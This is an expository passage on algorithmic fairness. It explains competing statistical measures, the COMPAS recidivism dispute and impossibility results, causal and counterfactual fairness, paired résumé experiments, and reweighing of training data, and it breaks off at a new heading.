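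Kusner and Loftus suggest that a causal model could estimate an unbiased version of loan repayment, which might mean predicting whether a person would have repaid if employers had not discriminated against them. Such an estimate could show how much of the repayment gap is due to discrimination, but it is a poor basis for a loan because borrowers have to repay from their actual income. It seems better to keep the label accurate and change the decision. A bank could predict who would repay a smaller or longer-term loan, and a court could use a prediction that someone will miss a hearing to send reminders instead of setting bail.

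## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

A tester can look for unfairness by comparing a model's past predictions with what happened in each group. This works without access to the weights, even if nobody can interpret the model or its owner keeps it secret. Deciding what to compare is difficult. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven measures, and a model that passes one can fail another.

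### Four measures

Most of the debate is about four measures. Three of them use the counts introduced earlier: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). N is the number of people in the group. The last column gives the values for the lender described earlier, with 1,000 past borrowers.

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | Formula | Lender |
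|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people who get a positive prediction | (TP + FP) / N | 78% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) | 30% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that turn out right, called the positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 92% |

The fourth measure, calibration within groups, applies to the score before anyone sets a threshold. For every score s and every group g, it requires

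P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

where Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome. If a calibrated model gives some men and some women a score of 0.7, then 70% of those men and 70% of those women have the outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker version, in which the two shares have to match each other but not the score itself. This version also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as ratings from 1 to 10.

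A calibrated model can still violate predictive parity, because PPV is calculated over everyone above the threshold, however high their scores. Suppose a calibrated model flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If the flagged people in one group all score 0.9 and those in the other all score 0.6, the PPV is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model predicts to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly divides by everyone the model predicts to have the outcome, which gives 1 minus the positive predictive value (PPV). One group can have the higher false positive rate while another has the higher 1 − PPV, as in the best-known dispute about these measures.

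### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, of bias against Black defendants. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The tool's maker, Northpointe, scored people from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, friends, work and housing, but not race.

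ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them with court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
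| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have scored low.

Northpointe replied that the last row was the right comparison. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was nearly the same for both groups. Anthony Flores and colleagues agreed with Northpointe. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias, and they found that the scores were well calibrated by race.

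Both sides were right about the numbers, because they divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica divided that number by all 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, which gives 45%. Dividing it by all 2,174 Black defendants COMPAS flagged gives 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. COMPAS would therefore look slightly biased against white people under the Encyclopedia's definition of the false positive rate.

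ProPublica's analysis had weaknesses, but they don't remove the gap in error rates. Some critics thought a cutoff of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher cutoff. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had applied the two-year limit correctly only to people who did not reoffend, so their data included too many people who did. This inflates the base rates and PPVs but has little effect on the error rates, because the FPR is calculated only among people with no new arrest and the FNR only among people with one.

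### Why the measures conflict

A gap like this can arise without any fault in the software. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

In group A, 500 people reoffend and 500 do not. The tool flags 400 of those who reoffend. These 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 100 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%.

In group B, only 200 people reoffend, and the tool flags 160 of them. By the same reasoning, it also flags 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, or 5%.

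The general formula follows the same steps. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN reoffenders, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the equation in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Making those rates equal would create a difference in PPV or FNR instead. If the tool flagged 20% of the non-reoffenders in group B, as it does in group A, it would flag 160 of them along with the 160 reoffenders. A flag would then be correct 50% of the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A.

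Differing base rates account for about 16 points of the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If the tool had had its overall PPV of 61% and overall FNR of 37% in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the remaining gap arises because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

There are two exceptions. The measures can agree if the base rates are equal, or if the tool predicts perfectly. (Strictly, it is enough for the tool to make no false positives, since the PPV is then 100% and the FPR zero in every group, but few real tools are that cautious.)

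In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They showed that no method can satisfy both calibration within groups and a version of equalized odds based on averages unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This version requires the groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who lack it.

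A short proof uses the fact that when scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who don't. Then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. If x is zero, y has to be 1, so prediction is perfect. If x is above zero, only one value of p solves the equation, so the groups have the same base rate.

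Requiring only near-equality does little to resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The proofs apply to a panel of human assessors as much as to software, because they don't depend on how the scores are produced.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, a model trained only to predict well is calibrated within groups. As its predictions approach the best possible, it departs further from equalized odds and demographic parity. A vendor who reports good calibration may therefore have done nothing specific to make the model fair.

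### Coins and rooms

One response to these results is that every imperfect predictor is bound to be unfair in some way. Hedden prefers another explanation, which is that fairness never required most of the measures. His argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a measure, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. Suppose people receive coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as each person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. This predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and relies on the one relevant fact, and no rival could be expected to do better.
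3. With some mixes of coins, this predictor violates ten of the eleven measures, even though the base rates are equal.

It follows that fairness requires none of the ten. In his example, room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels indicate, the results are:

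| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Calibration within groups is the only measure that Hedden's example does not rule out, because a predictor that uses each person's true chance as their score cannot violate it. This does not prove that fairness requires calibration, so Hedden gives a separate argument. If calibration failed, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

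Calibration is not enough to ensure fairness. A lender could ignore the incomes of applicants from one group and give all of them the group's average repayment rate of 60% as their score. The scores would be calibrated, since 60% of these applicants do repay. But if the lender approves only people who score above 80%, it would refuse all of them, including those who would have scored 95% if it had used their full files.

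Rooms are not much like races, since nobody has oppressed the occupants of room B and the room has no effect on anyone's coin. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample can refute a claim about what fairness always requires. The logic is correct, but it has limited force in practice. If thousands of people were assigned to two rooms at random, both rooms would have almost the same mix of coins, and the error rates would nearly match. A large gap between large groups therefore still shows that something other than chance sorted the people, even if the predictor is not to blame.

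A critique summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the rejected measures might still be necessary for some of those systems. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen instead doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. People do not think an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

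### Clear cases and marginal cases

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to 50:50. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought this problem, known as infra-marginality, into the debate about algorithms. In their view, fairness concerns the people near the threshold, so the least risky person a court detains should be equally risky in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they vary with the spread of risk in each group even if the court applies the same standard to everyone.

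Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders in a group, an FPR of 20%. The police start arresting another 500 people in that group for trivial offences, each with a 5% chance of reoffending. The tool flags none of them. About 475 of them do not reoffend, so the FPR falls to 100 out of 975, or about 10%. The tool now looks much fairer to the group, even though it still wrongly flags the same 100 people and the police have arrested 500 more.

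This is a strong reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of unfairness. But a group's spread of scores depends partly on how much information the model has about its members. When a group's records are poor, as with the incomplete family histories of Black patients, the model cannot distinguish between its members and gives them scores closer to the group average. An auditor who attributes the resulting errors to an innocent difference in risk would miss a fault that better data could correct.

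### What a score means for one person

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Lily Hu rejects the main argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever someone's group. Hu points out that people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, Emily, a white woman aged 20, gets a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but in 67.5% of women, 92.5% of men, and 70% of white women aged 20.

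The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but a judge cannot tell from this which figure applies to Emily. This is the reference class problem, which has troubled probability theorists since the nineteenth century. Calibrating the scores for more groups reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong.

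Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, for example, reoffended at roughly the same rate, but ProPublica found that about 61% of the men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Hu shows that calibration by race does not reveal anyone's individual risk. Kleinberg and colleagues still give a more modest reason to want calibration. If the same score corresponded to different risks in different groups, people who relied on the scores would have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

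The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different measure, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that every calibrated model passes this test, but so do some uncalibrated ones. Suppose that two thirds of one group and one third of another have the outcome. A model that gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second 1/2 is uncalibrated, but it passes because both scores are 1/6 too high.

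The coin example doesn't rule out this measure, because the average score in both rooms is 0.5, the same as the base rate. Stewart and colleagues prove that the measure, although weaker than calibration, also conflicts with the average-score version of equalized odds, with the same two exceptions. It is a crude check as well, because a tool could pass while giving the safest members of a group the highest scores and the most dangerous the lowest.

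COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so there is more than one way to apply the idea to them, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* presents four. A rough version compares the share of each group flagged with the share who reoffended. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, 7 points more than the share who reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, 5 points less than the share who reoffended. By this version, differences in reoffending do not fully explain the difference in predictions.

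### Errors as a sign of unequal concern

Others who think error rates matter see them as evidence of how much a decision-maker cares about each group. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Hellman looks instead at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, that ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool tended to overestimate the risk of Black defendants and underestimate the risk of white defendants.

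Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. She prefers to respond by making the tool more accurate, which may require using race to set how much weight the model gives other inputs. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

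Babic and Johnson King's *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* develops the idea of concern into a general theory in which fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups rather than on the outcomes those groups receive. They too treat a difference in the ratio of errors as initial evidence that something is wrong.

This evidence can be misleading, however. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor treats both rooms alike. A decision-maker's thresholds are better evidence. If wrongly detaining someone does harm F and wrongly releasing someone does harm M, detention is worthwhile on average when the risk of reoffending is above F/(F + M). A judge who detains Black defendants above a 40% risk and white defendants only above a 60% risk shows unequal concern, whatever the error rates. The judge is treating wrongful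 detention as two thirds as bad as wrongful release when the defendant is Black, and one and a half times as bad when the defendant is white.

A judge can also apply one threshold to everyone while relying on a model that works badly for some of them. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) argues that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. The injustice is worse if the poor performance results from training on an unjust past, or if a powerful body such as a state endorses the model.

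In reply to the coin example, they say that the predictor's errors have an innocent statistical explanation, and that the case involves no background injustice and nothing at stake. If the same people lost money round after round, the case would start to seem less fair, and even less so if they had also suffered injustice.

This principle focuses on what a developer could have done, so it would count heavily against an organisation that left a better version of its model unused. But "performance" could mean accuracy, calibration or either kind of error, so applying the principle still requires choosing a measure. The principle also doesn't specify how large a loss is disproportionate.

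### Looking beyond the single decision

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, objects to the premise, accepted by nearly everyone in this debate, that a decision procedure should be assessed in isolation. He argues that the impossibility results are a product of this narrow focus. Inequality gives groups different base rates, and institutions then attach heavy consequences to a prediction. A measure that compares only predictions and outcomes takes both the inequality and the consequences as given. In an earlier paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu write that it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to call a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness.

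*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that existing theories, including statistical theories of fairness, cannot fully explain why two algorithms seem morally different. Both track crime patterns, spread their harms unevenly across demographic groups and operate under structural injustice. But the unequal burden is particularly troubling when forecasts depend on historical crime data that injustice has shaped.

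Green's objection does not make the measures useless, because judges must decide on bail before society becomes more equal. But it does give counties more remedies to choose from. Hedden disagrees with Green about much else but reaches a similar practical conclusion. He compares a risk tool to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. The city could add exemptions, but it might do better to keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a county might leave an accurate score alone and change what happens to people with high scores.

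### Bail, loans and the cost of errors

Which gap in error rates matters most depends on whom each error hurts. In bail decisions, the gap in false positive rates matters most because those errors hurt defendants. When a lender predicts repayment, false negatives hurt applicants, so the gap in false negative rates matters most. Some computer scientists use "equal opportunity" to mean equality in false negative rates alone.

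The same scores can favour different groups depending on how they are used. Chouldechova notes that some officials use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. If Broward County had offered such help to everyone with a COMPAS score of 5 or more, it would have missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones, so white defendants would have had more reason to complain. A developer therefore cannot certify a score as fair without knowing how the deployer will use it.

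The threshold depends on the relative costs of false positives and false negatives, and no training procedure can choose it. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive in the settings where these tools are of interest. By the formula F/(F + M), a court would detain anyone whose risk is above 28% under the lower estimate, or above about 6% under the upper one. In ProPublica's somewhat inflated data, 31% of the people with low scores had a new arrest, so the upper estimate would probably justify jailing most of them too. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would put the threshold at 91%, but even among the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk, only about 61% reoffended.

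For loans, the costs are easier to measure, but they fall on different parties. If a bank earns £1,000 when a borrower repays and loses £4,000 when one defaults, its most profitable policy is to lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If being wrongly refused also costs an applicant £1,000, counting that loss lowers the threshold to 67%. The bank has no commercial reason to count it, so a regulator or the bank's own policy would have to require it. (A full calculation would also include the harm that a default does to the borrower.)

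With calibrated scores, a single threshold treats people with the same score alike but usually leaves the groups with different error rates. Equalising the error rates usually requires different thresholds or less accurate scores. With different thresholds, a court would release one defendant and jail another with the same 55% risk because of their race. Whether that is ever justified is a moral and legal question. Greater accuracy avoids the dilemma because it can reduce errors in both groups. Milder consequences also help because wrong predictions then do less damage.

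All of this assumes that the label can be trusted. In the earlier example of unequal policing, a model that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups. But it would rate group B as twice as risky as group A, even though both groups offended equally often. Of the four measures, only demographic parity would reveal this difference, because it does not use the label. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a false difference from a real one, and even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the base rates really differ. The measure is therefore most useful as a check when there is reason to doubt the label, or as a goal when a benefit should be shared equally regardless of the predictions.

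## Asking whether the decision would have differed for another group

These four measures compare whole groups, so a model can satisfy one of them and still treat individuals badly. A lender could achieve demographic parity by approving the best applicants from one group and a random selection from the other. An applicant who complains of discrimination usually means that she herself would have got the loan if she had been white or a man. Researchers have based both formal definitions and an experiment on this complaint.

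### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, which researchers call individual fairness. Someone first assigns every pair of people, x and y, a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that they do not differ in any way that matters for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

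|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p(x) is the chance that x gets a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule, because a lender with a cutoff of 80% always approves an applicant who scores 81% and always refuses one who scores 79%. To comply, the lender would have to decide partly at random near the cutoff, so that the chance of approval rises gradually with the score.

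The difficulty is choosing the distances. Darnell, the applicant in Hellman's example, has a low income because employers turned him down for being Black. He could count as similar to a white applicant who earns the same, or to one who earns what Darnell would have earned without discrimination. Either choice gives a consistent set of distances, but a lender might refuse him under the first and approve him under the second. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distances is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could impose the distances or a civil rights organisation could propose them, and that they should be public. Publishing them would make disagreements about them visible but would not resolve them.

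### A diagram of an admissions decision

Another approach is to ask what caused the decision. Researchers draw a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means the first affects the second. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, recounted in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. A larger share of the women had applied to departments with many applicants for each place. The diagram for this case has an arrow from sex to department, another from department to admission, and a possible third directly from sex to admission.

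*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a simplified version with two departments. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to sciences, which admits 80% of its applicants. The rest apply to arts, which admits 10%. Neither department considers sex.

women: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

men: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

A university that admitted 45% of women and 59% of men in every department would have the same overall gap of 14 percentage points, but there the cause would be plain sex discrimination. The overall admission rates alone are not enough to tell whether discrimination caused the gap.

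### Counterfactual fairness

A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define this with an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would have made if the attribute had been a′. The equation has to hold for every prediction y and every alternative a′. Both sides concern the same person, who actually has attribute a and features x. But changing the attribute also changes whatever it affects, so a woman might have applied to a different department if she had been a man.

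One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People in group B also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose that the redness of a car, on some scale, equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 if the driver is in group B. The insurer can check its price for a driver in group B whose car scores 5 in three steps:

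1. Work out what the data imply about the driver. The aggressiveness must be 3.
2. Change the group to A and recalculate. The driver's car would have scored 3.
3. Run the pricing model on both versions and compare the results.

In this example, leaving out the protected attribute creates the unfairness. A model that charges £100 per point of redness fails the test because it charges £500 in one case and £300 in the other. A model that also takes the driver's group as an input can subtract the 2 points that come from the group and charge £300 in both.

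Most applications require much stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues tested their method by predicting first-year grades in survey data on 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect undergraduate grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades, and that all three also depend on a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which race and sex do not affect. A model that used only its estimate of knowledge had errors about 6% larger than a model that used everything. That is a modest loss of accuracy, but the fairness of the result depends on the assumed diagram, and Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable.

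### Which paths the law forbids

Suppose the first university still has unequal departments but also adds five percentage points to every man's chance of admission. The gap grows from 14 points to 19. Five points come through the direct path from sex to admission, and 14 through the indirect path via the department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst asks what share of women the university would admit if it treated their applications as men's but left them in the departments they chose. The answer is 50%, five points more than the actual 45%.

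A gap can also arise through a spurious path, in which the attribute does not cause the difference. For example, if defendants of one race are younger on average, and a tool for predicting reoffending gives young people higher scores, the average scores will differ by race even though race does not affect anyone's age.

Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct path with disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious paths with disparate impact. Business necessity determines which of these indirect and spurious paths an employer may use. *PopResume* (2026), which tests language models that screen résumés, similarly divides the indirect paths into those that business necessity permits and those that amount to redlining.

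The match is only approximate. In the Eastleigh swimming pool case, the council based the price on whether people had reached pension age, so sex affected the price through an intermediate step. A causal diagram would show an indirect path, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination. American law also requires intent for disparate treatment, and a causal diagram doesn't represent intent. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that a threshold can widen a disparity. If a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men, a model that predicts hiring from sex alone and selects everyone with a predicted chance above 50% will hire all the men and none of the women. Business necessity might justify a path's contribution to the original two-point gap but not what the threshold adds to that contribution.

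Separating the paths can reveal discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, women at a company do their jobs better than men, but a biased executive gives men extra pay that cancels the difference. If a woman there had been a man, she would have earned the same salary, because she would have gained the extra pay but lost the reward for better work. Her salary is therefore counterfactually fair, even though the executive is discriminating.

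Path-specific fairness avoids this problem by forbidding some paths and allowing others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a university that lets race affect admissions through applicants' preparation for college, but not through their access to coaching for the entrance test. Somebody still has to make the moral judgement about which paths to allow. The effect along each path is also difficult to estimate if something unrecorded affects several items in the diagram. For example, if better-prepared applicants tend to choose sciences and the files do not record preparation, an analyst may mistake the effect of preparation for the effect of the department. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) handles this uncertainty by seeking a range for each effect instead of a single figure.

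### When fairness requires a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a university that enforced these definitions when choosing among 100,000 applicants for a limited number of places. One group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower preparation and test scores on average. The admissions committee saw only race and test score, and it wanted more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. For each causal definition they tried, another policy would have produced more of both. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it required the university to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score.

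Suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 90% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. No one has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if all of them have exactly that chance. If her counterfactual self could have had any score, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance. The same argument, starting from someone in the other group, shows that everyone in her own group must have a 90% chance too. The university would therefore have to give everyone the same chance, which is 10% if it has places for only a tenth of applicants.

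This depends on race affecting different people's scores by different amounts. If it lowered every score in one group by exactly 50 points, the committee could add 50 points and satisfy the definition without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely, which seems right.

They also prove that, for almost every possible population, most of the causal definitions lead to policies that every decision-maker of a certain type would consider worse than an available alternative. These decision-makers rank applicants within each group the same way and differ only in how much they value diversity. The theorem does not prove that every group or applicant would be worse off, and it leaves out people who think race should never count or who value the procedure for its own sake. The better policies also set a separate admission threshold for each group, which may be unlawful.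 Still, a university that wants a diverse class and students who graduate has good reason not to make counterfactual fairness a strict requirement.

### The paired test

A paired test addresses a narrower question, which an experiment can answer. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers and randomly assigned them white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. The two sets of résumés therefore differed systematically only in the names, so the comparison did not require a causal diagram of the applicants' lives. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and the gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer.

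The experiment also varied the quality of the résumés. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments, better résumés drew 30% more callbacks than weaker ones under white-sounding names, but quality made no significant difference under Black-sounding names. A test that used only weak résumés would therefore have found a smaller gap. Self-described equal opportunity employers discriminated as much as the others.

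Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly 9%. The earlier study found a much larger gap, but it covered different kinds of employer, so the comparison is weak evidence that discrimination has declined. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so an employer one standard deviation above the average had a gap of 4.0 points and one the same distance below had a gap of 0.2.

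Employers contacted men and women about equally often on average, but J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes that some favoured women and others favoured men. The average alone would have hidden both kinds of discrimination. Discrimination at a single company is hard to measure, however, because the experiment sent only about 770 applications to each, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of three percentage points.

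### Can a test change only a person's race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute the diagrams' assumption that an analyst can change one arrow and leave everything else as it was. They compare this to a diagram that treats being Catholic as a cause of attending mass on Sunday. Attending mass is part of what Catholicism is, so an analyst who imagined all Catholics going to a synagogue on Saturday instead would be changing the category itself, not just one of its effects. In their view, sex also consists partly of social patterns, such as the steering of men towards mathematics. If so, asking how a university would treat women if both sexes applied equally to study mathematics means asking about a different social category.

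They add that these social meanings explain why sex discrimination matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. But this is not the same sort of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance. The difference would be hard to explain if sex were only a bodily trait.

Hu's charge that such tests are circular concerns the choice of what to hold fixed, as the admissions example shows. The first university treats men and women alike if the analyst holds the department fixed, but there is a gap of 14 points if the department can vary. To choose between these answers, the analyst must first decide whether the university may fairly let department choice count against women, which is much of what the test was supposed to find out. Once the analyst has settled on a standard by other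 means, a test can still measure how far a decision departs from it.

Defenders of paired tests reply that an experimenter doesn't have to change anyone's race. Kusner and colleagues describe changing the names on job applications as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race. Employers in the résumé experiments saw only a résumé, and changing the name on it changed how many of them called, whatever race is. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't explain why a gap between names is discrimination when a gap between typefaces would not be. That explanation requires an account of what the names mean to employers. The defence also does little for counterfactual fairness, which depends on the grades and income an applicant would have had after a whole life as a member of another race.

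### What a paired test misses

Paired tests avoid some of the problems with the statistical measures. They don't need a label, so biased arrest records or job ratings cannot distort the result, and differences in base rates do not matter because both applications have the same contents. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different scores proves that the name affected the score, though measuring the average effect takes many pairs. (Researchers now run such tests on language models too.)

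The main weakness of paired tests is that they miss indirect discrimination, because they hold fixed the inputs through which it works. The bank in the neighbourhood example decided by area alone, so it would give two applications from the same address the same answer, whatever the applicant's group. It would pass a paired test despite the 80-point gap between the groups. The factory that dismisses everyone under 175 cm would pass too. To find such disparities, a tester has to compare the results for real applicants and then ask whether the rule that produced them is justified.

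A paired test also can detect discrimination only in the signal the tester changes and at the stage of the process the tester observes. An employer might call back men and women equally often and then offer the women lower pay. A résumé model might ignore first names but mark down graduates of women's colleges, and a test that changed only the names would miss this. The tester could change the college as well, but the employer could then argue that the two applicants no longer had the same qualifications.

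## Training classifiers to reduce disparities

A developer who finds a disparity in a model can change the data before training, change the training procedure, or adjust the model's decisions afterwards. All three methods use the protected attribute, or an estimate of it, at some stage. They differ mainly in which measure of fairness they can satisfy and whether the deployer has to know each new applicant's group.

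### Reweighing the training data

Suppose an employer has files on 100 past applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Managers rated 30 people in group A and 10 in group B as suitable, and the employer wants a model that predicts this rating. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, propose reweighing, which leaves every file as it is but makes some files count for more than others during training. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

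weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of files that would have this combination if ratings were unrelated to group, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. For suitable people in group A, the weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
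| Group B, suitable | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, unsuitable | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted rate of 40%. During training, a mistake about a suitable person in group B adds three times as much to the total error as a mistake about a suitable person in group A.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, massaging, which changes the labels. The employer would relabel ten people in group B as suitable and ten in group A as unsuitable, choosing the people a preliminary model places closest to the borderline. A third method, preferential sampling, duplicates some borderline files and deletes others.

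They tested these methods on US census data by predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary decision tree predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women, and deleting sex from the inputs left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%.

Reweighing equalises the labels in the training data, which does not guarantee equal predictions. If the employer's files include a test score that perfectly separates the people rated suitable from the rest, the most accurate rule is still to select everyone with a high score, whatever the weights. The model therefore selects 30 people from group A and 10 from group B, as before. But in the earlier neighbourhood example, reweighing would close the gap completely, because the applicant's area predicted approval only by revealing the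 group. Reweighing thus reduces disparities more when an input is purely a proxy for the group than when it predicts the label within each group.

### Training under a constraint

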